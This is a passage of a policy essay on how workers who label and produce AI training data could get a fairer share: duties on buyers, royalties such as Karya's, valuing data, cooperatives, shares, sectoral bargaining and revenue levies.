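Duties on the buyer are harder to avoid by moving the work, because they apply wherever the buyer sends it. Suppose a Kenyan firm charges a developer $12.50 an hour and its labellers take home $1.50. Doubling their pay adds at least $1.50 an hour, or 12 per cent of the price. If only Kenya requires the increase, a firm in another country can underbid the Kenyan firm. Moving the contract to Uganda or the Philippines saves the developer much less if it has to ensure that every supplier pays a local living wage. For a developer that spends 4 per cent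 of its revenue on data, a 12 per cent rise in the price of all that data would cost about half a per cent of revenue.

The Indonesian evidence supports this reasoning because pressure on the brands did less damage to employment than the national minimum wage did. Costa Rica and Congo show its limits. A buyer facing penalties for abuses can drop its poorest suppliers instead of improving them, and may prefer to buy from countries where audits are easy. A duty on buyers therefore needs a rule about leaving suppliers, such as the Accord's two-year commitment or a long notice period. The 2026 changes to the EU's due diligence directive may help a little, because companies no longer have to end a relationship with a supplier whose abuses they cannot stop.

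Local duties are still necessary. A labeller in Nairobi can complain to a Kenyan inspector or labour court far more easily than to a supervisor in Dublin, and only Kenya can enforce its own minimum wage and redundancy rules. Ideally, the local employer would be responsible for paying the wage and the client for paying a price that covers it, with both liable if workers go unpaid. Kenya could add this liability to its law without waiting for Europe. Kenya would risk less if Uganda, Ghana and the Philippines did the same at the same time, since clients could not then avoid liability by moving work between these countries.

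## How could data workers get a share of the profits?

Minimum standards can raise how much data workers earn per hour, but they don't give workers a right to share in what the data earns later. Workers with that right would get another payment each time somebody sold the data or the company using it made money.

A man at a garment factory in Karur, in southern India, irons clothes for six to eight hours a day with a camera on his forehead. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* reports that the recordings bring him about 10,000 rupees a month, a little over $100, on top of his wages. The firm can keep selling copies to companies that train machines. Doubling his fee would give him more money now, whether or not the videos sold. A share of each sale might bring him nothing for years, or far more than the doubled fee. Someone with debts has good reason to take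 the money now, so a share of sales helps poor workers most when it comes on top of decent pay.

### What would it cost to double pay?

Doubling what Mercor paid its contractors in the first half of 2026 would have cost about $409 million, or two-thirds of the $614 million in gross revenue that The Information reported for the company. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI takes in about $20 billion in half a year, so paying for the whole increase would have cost it about 2 per cent of its revenue. The same increase would have cost Anthropic 1.2 per cent of its revenue.

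These percentages are too high for any one client, because Mercor's clients would share the bill, but they are too low in other respects. If Mercor added its usual margin, clients would pay an extra $614 million. Mercor has also kept growing, and Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that Mercor's gross revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October. At that rate, doubling pay would cost about $1 billion every six months, or 5 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Workers at other intermediaries would want the same increase, and developers might respond by buying fewer hours.

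Revenue is also different from profit. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses in the second and third quarters were about $21 billion, and paying out $409 million would have increased them by 2 per cent. A company losing that much can evidently find the money, but it has no profits to pay it from.

Some data workers earn far less than Mercor's contractors. The same $409 million would give nearly 200,000 people working 40 hours a week an extra $2 an hour for six months, more than doubling the pay of a typical Kenyan labeller. Developers could afford either increase, but higher pay alone would not give labellers ownership of anything after the project ended.

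### Royalties on resold data

Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, pays people in Indian villages to record, transcribe and check material in their own languages. Its co-founder explains how it divides the money in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025). When a client pays $100 for a dataset, about $75 goes to the workers and $25 covers Karya's costs. If another client later pays $100 for the same dataset, all of it goes to the workers as royalties. Karya divides the royalties according to the hours each person worked, so it does not have to judge whose recordings were most useful.

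This works only if the first client lets Karya sell the data to others. Chopra said that a client who wants exclusive data pays about ten times as much. If an exclusive sale brought in $1,000 and workers got three-quarters of it, they would have $750 at once. If ordinary sales brought in $100 each, workers would get $75 from the first and the full $100 from each later one, so it would take eight sales for them to earn more than $750. Many developers may want a basic collection of spoken Kannada, a language of southern India, but far fewer will want a test written for one bank's software.

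Karya paid about $5 an hour in 2023, nearly 20 times India's minimum wage, according to TIME. NDTV reported a rate of 450 rupees, still about $5, in February 2026. A teacher named Chandrika earned $31.30 for around six hours of reading aloud, roughly what she kept from a month of teaching after bus fares. But there was little work. Each worker TIME interviewed had finished all 1,287 tasks available on the project, which took about six hours and paid just under $50, including an accuracy bonus.

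By then Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 workers, or $29 each. That was slightly more than the average Karya worker had earned in wages, but only about six hours' pay at Karya's rate. None of the workers TIME met had received any royalties. There seems to be no more recent public total, since Karya's website lists wages but not royalties. The table combines figures from TIME, Karya's website and Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025).

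| Date | Workers who had joined | Total wages paid | Average per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | About 30,000 | Nearly $800,000 | $27 |
| January 2026 | 134,565 | $3.2 million | $24 |
| July 2026 | More than 200,000 | $4.42 million | $22 or less |

The later averages may understate what active workers earn, because some people who join may not have done any tasks yet. A few earn much more, including a woman in Andhra Pradesh who has made $2,762. Still, Karya has so far paid many people a small amount each. It always described the work as a supplement, and in 2023 it planned to stop giving people work once they had earned $1,500, although nobody had come close.

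Karya's model also depends on donors. In 2023 grants paid the salaries of all 24 full-time staff. More recently, Karya reported that workers received 81 per cent of its revenue from data contracts, a larger share than Mercor's contractors get. A commercial rival without grants would struggle to match that share.

Some of Karya's largest projects will never pay royalties. Nearly 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects that Karya and its partners are making freely available. Free data helps researchers build tools for languages that big companies neglect, but nobody will pay for another copy. Open Future's *NOODL* (2026) describes an African data licence, so far covering a single dataset, that sets different terms for users in the Global South. In principle, such a licence could keep data free for a Kenyan university but require an American company to offer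 something in return.

Policy Circle calls Karya's royalties "thin" and notes that commercial firms prefer to buy data outright because tracking claims is a burden. Tracking is fairly easy when the data itself is sold, because the seller knows who bought it and can pay the workers after each sale. It is much harder once a developer has trained a model on the data. The model may earn money for years without anyone buying the data again, and royalties on resales would give the workers none of that money.

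### Why is it hard to say what one label added?

Each training example changes numbers throughout the model, and later examples change the same numbers again, so nobody can point to the part that came from one label. An obvious way to measure a label's contribution is to train the model twice:

value of a label = performance with all the data − performance without that label.

Valuing each label by how much worse the model performs without it fails when labels overlap. Suppose two workers label the same rare road sign. The model recognises 80 per cent of signs without their labels and 90 per cent with either one or both. Removing just one label changes nothing, so each has a value of zero, although together they added ten percentage points.

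The Shapley value, used earlier to divide $1,000 between a firm and its workers, gives each label five points. But calculating it exactly requires training and testing a model on every possible combination of labels, and 20 labels have more than a million combinations.

Researchers therefore use approximations. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) describe methods that estimate, without retraining the model, how removing an example would affect it, and others that compare copies of a model saved during training. Many of these methods are still impractical for the largest language models. Methods that need less computation look for similarities between the training text and the model's answers, but Kandpal and Raffel doubt they are accurate enough to decide what people are paid.

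Data-valuation methods are more useful for large batches. A developer can train a small model with and without 10,000 answers written by nurses, then compare the results on medical questions. The difference could help set a price for the batch or a bonus for the team. The methods can also find examples that are probably mislabelled.

They cannot produce an objective wage for each person. The result depends on the test, so a Swahili label may look worthless if the developer tests the model only in English. It also depends on what other people submitted. If one of the two workers in the road-sign example submitted the same label from a second account, three labels would share the ten points and that worker would get two-thirds of them. And a higher test score does not measure how much more customers will pay.

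If the value of data is measured at all, it is better to measure it for a whole dataset and then divide the workers' share among them according to hours worked or tasks accepted. Careful workers would get no more than careless ones, but everyone could check the calculation.

European copyright law lets authors claim more money if their original fee turns out to be disproportionately low compared with what their work later earns. *Bridging the Workers’ Data Value Gap* (Rättzén, 2025) examines how to apply this kind of claim to work that later becomes data, including how to apportion the value and account for pay already received. A data worker's long written answer might count as an author's work, but a box drawn around a car in an image almost certainly would not.

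### Paying for data as labour

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by the economist Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and four co-authors, including Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, proposes treating users' data as labour. It criticises technology companies for regarding this data as capital, a by-product of a free service that they can collect and keep. Paying people for useful data would give them a reason to produce more and better data. Because individuals have little power against a large platform, the proposal also relies on competition between platforms, government rules and unions of people who supply data.

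Paid labellers already receive wages, so the proposal would mainly benefit people who supply data without pay. But it could help labellers indirectly. A chatbot user who clicks a thumbs-up does a little of a paid rater's job, and a developer has less reason to hire raters while millions of users do this for free. A union that represented both users and raters could bargain over both sources of ratings.

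Developers sometimes pay for text when its owner can refuse access. Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, according to Quartz (2026). That money goes to Reddit, not to the people who wrote the posts.

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 from scratch. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute, which is slow typing but leaves no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage in 167 countries. At that speed and wage, a thousand words cost $2.14 and a trillion cost $2.14 billion.

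For every model, the text would have cost more than the training, which here includes hardware, energy and, for some models, researchers' salaries. The text would usually have cost between 10 and 1,000 times as much. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. The text would also have cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies Kandpal and Raffel examined, and more than all of it for three.

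Their assumptions about wages and speed are deliberately low. By this method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. However, the cost of replacing something can be much higher than what a buyer would pay for it. If developers had to commission every word, they would train on far less text. Writers can also sell the same text to many developers, as Karya does with recordings, so ten buyers could split the cost. The estimate is good evidence that models depend on an enormous amount of unpaid work, but it is a poor guide to what each writer would earn in a market.

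Opponents of payment compare a model to a human reader, such as a programmer who learns from a blog post, gets a promotion and owes the blogger nothing. Kandpal and Raffel set out this argument fairly, but they point out that a language model can compete with the people whose writing it learned from. A model might replace thousands of bloggers, which no single programmer could do.

A second worry is that only the richest companies could afford to pay. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties, which a small developer would pay only as it earned money. Individual payments might still be tiny. If OpenAI paid 1 per cent of $40 billion in annual revenue to 100 million writers, each would get $4 a year. The same $400 million would matter much more to a smaller group of people who label data for a living.

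### Worker-owned cooperatives

In a worker cooperative, the members own the business, usually have one vote each, and divide any surplus according to the work they did. A cooperative of data workers could sell directly to AI developers and keep the profit that an intermediary's shareholders now receive.

*Can data work be fair for all, Mr. Seshadri?*, published on the German development ministry's website BMZ Digital.Global, calls Karya the world's first data cooperative, but Karya's legal structure is different. According to TIME, an American non-profit controls two Indian companies, one of which has to donate its profits to the other. Chopra says the workers own the datasets "in principle", but there is no sign that they elect the managers. There seems to be no established labelling company owned by its workers.

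Stocksy, a Canadian stock photography agency owned by its contributors, is a closer example. When it launched in 2013, it paid photographers half the price of a standard licence, much more than its big competitors usually paid. But its customers can see who took a photograph and may want that person's style, which is seldom true for buyers of labelled street scenes.

The direct gain for data workers might be modest. If a cooperative could run on $25 of each $100, as Karya says it does, its members would receive $75. Mercor's contractors now get about $67, so the cooperative would pay them 12 per cent more. The members would also own a business that might become valuable.

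A workers' cooperative would find it difficult to raise money. A supplier to AI developers needs recruiters, software and enough cash to pay thousands of people before the client pays. Mercor can raise money by selling shares, but workers who sell most of the votes to investors no longer control the business. A cooperative could get some of the money from non-voting shares or from government or charity loans. A small cooperative would have a better chance in a field where its members are hard to replace, such as checking medical advice in Kikuyu.

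### Shares and profit-sharing for contractors

AI companies could also give contractors shares, as they do with employees. At Mercor's November 2026 valuation, a tenth of the company would be worth $2 billion. That would be about $67,000 each for the 30,000 people who work for it in a typical week, or less than $400 each for the more than five million people in what Mercor calls its network. The company would need a rule for allocating the shares, such as one share for a certain number of paid hours, and its present owners' stakes would shrink.

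Shares in an AI developer would be worth much more than shares in most intermediaries. On Anthropic's first day of trading, 0.1 per cent of the company was worth about $1.75 billion, more than four times what Mercor paid all its contractors in the first half of the year. Workers could also sell Anthropic shares easily because they trade publicly.

Ride-hailing companies have tried something similar. Uber paid its drivers about $300 million in bonuses when it went public in 2019 and let some of them use the money to buy shares. Juno, a smaller competitor in New York, went further and promised its drivers shares in the company. When Gett, another ride-hailing firm, bought Juno for $200 million in 2017, it cancelled the scheme and offered drivers small cash payments. Juno's drivers had helped build the business, but they had no power to stop the owners from changing the terms. An independent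 trust that held the shares from the start would have protected the drivers better.

Sharing profits in cash is simpler, but it requires a profit. OpenAI and Appen currently make none, so a ten per cent share would pay workers nothing. A share of revenue would pay workers sooner, but it would add to an unprofitable company's losses.

Shares and profit-sharing both move risk on to the people least able to bear it. A labeller who accepts shares in place of wages could lose their job and their savings at the same time. The risk is acceptable if the shares come on top of full pay, and a fund that held shares in several companies would reduce it further.

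### Bargaining across a whole industry

Doctorow prefers sectoral bargaining, in which workers across an industry negotiate one contract with all the main employers, so that no employer can undercut the others by paying less. In the interview with Lacy, he argued against relying on copyright, because 40 years of stronger copyright had made artists poorer and media companies richer. He thinks collective bargaining is the only thing that has stopped AI "in its tracks" in the creative industries.

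His example is the Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood screenwriters. Its members went on strike on 2 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and could return to work on 27 September. The studios had wanted to leave AI until 2026. Under the contract, a company cannot require a writer to use AI, according to Fortune (2023). Screenwriters can therefore choose to work as centaurs without studios being able to make them reverse centaurs. Most minimum rates rose by 5 per cent, then by 4 and 3.5 per cent in later years, according to DLA Piper (2023). Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024) called the result a "remarkable victory" that matters for all workers.

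The writers won much less on training data. Their 2023 contract preserved the union's right to challenge studios that used scripts to train AI, but it did not settle whether writers should be paid. The 2026 contract keeps the earlier protections and adds a duty to notify the union. According to a WGA summary, if a studio licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system, the union can ask to discuss the licence and any money for writers. The contract does not set a payment, and Jackson Lewis, a law firm, describes the union's approach as one of transparency and notice.

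Writers' guild members accepted the new contract by a large majority. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* reports that 4,738 people voted, down from about 9,000 in 2023.

Members of the same union have long received residuals, which are further payments made when a company reuses a film or programme they wrote. For a one-hour episode on Netflix, the standard residuals over three years will rise from $87,546 to $93,895 under the 2026 contract. Writers also get a bonus if enough subscribers watch. A union can therefore win a lasting share of what its members' work earns. But a developer cannot easily trace a data worker's label through a model, whereas a screenplay has named authors and the studio knows where it is streaming the programme.

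Like the writers, data workers would be bargaining with only a few buyers. About half a dozen AI developers buy expert data in bulk, so a single agreement with all of them would cover much of the market. The workers themselves have less in common with the writers. The guild has more than 11,000 members with skills that studios could not quickly replace, while data work is done by millions of people in many countries, most of whom have never met. Someone without savings also could not strike for nearly five months, as the writers did.

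American law is a further obstacle. Employers may agree to negotiate together, but a union generally cannot force them to. Doctorow slightly overstates this restriction when he writes, in an essay that The Living Library excerpts, that "virtually no other workers" are allowed to bargain in this way. Independent contractors lack even the ordinary right to bargain. In some other countries, including France, the government can extend an agreement to every employer in an industry. Kenya or India could use a similar rule for outsourcing firms. Specialists who are hard to replace could try to negotiate with developers first.

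### Taxes that reach the countries where the work is done

Governments could tax AI companies' revenue or profits and send part of the money to the countries where data workers live, though no country does this yet. Such a tax would not require anyone to trace a label or organise a strike.

An Indian government committee proposed something close to this in December 2025. It recommended that AI developers have the right to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and pay royalties in return. Creators could not opt out, and developers would owe nothing until they started selling their products (European Commission, 2025). *AI use of original work* (Matthan, 2025) explains that the fee would be a percentage of global revenue, which a new national body would pass on to registered creators. Matthan calls the plan "a reverse Robin Hood proposal".

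A village worker who labels images would receive nothing under this plan, because the money is for copyright holders. But a government could adapt the method. A 1 per cent levy on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at their third-quarter pace, would raise about $1.08 billion a year. If half of that went to countries in proportion to their paid hours of data work, the $540 million they received each year would be more than 100 times what Karya has paid in wages since it began. Each government could put its share into health insurance or pensions for data workers, rather than send millions of people a few dollars each.

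A levy on revenue would hit companies that make losses, and they could pass some of it on to customers. A levy on profits would avoid this but might raise nothing for years. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies would pay nothing until they made such profits, so the promise does nothing for today's workers.

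The bigger difficulty is political, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going, and Kenya would have even less power to resist. India could resist more easily because developers want its customers. A group of countries acting together would also be harder to punish than one.

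A government might also spend the money on something other than data workers. A treaty could require it to keep a separate fund for them, with workers on the board, and intermediaries would have to report the hours worked in each country. If the fund counted past hours as well as present ones, it could keep paying people after a model took over their work.
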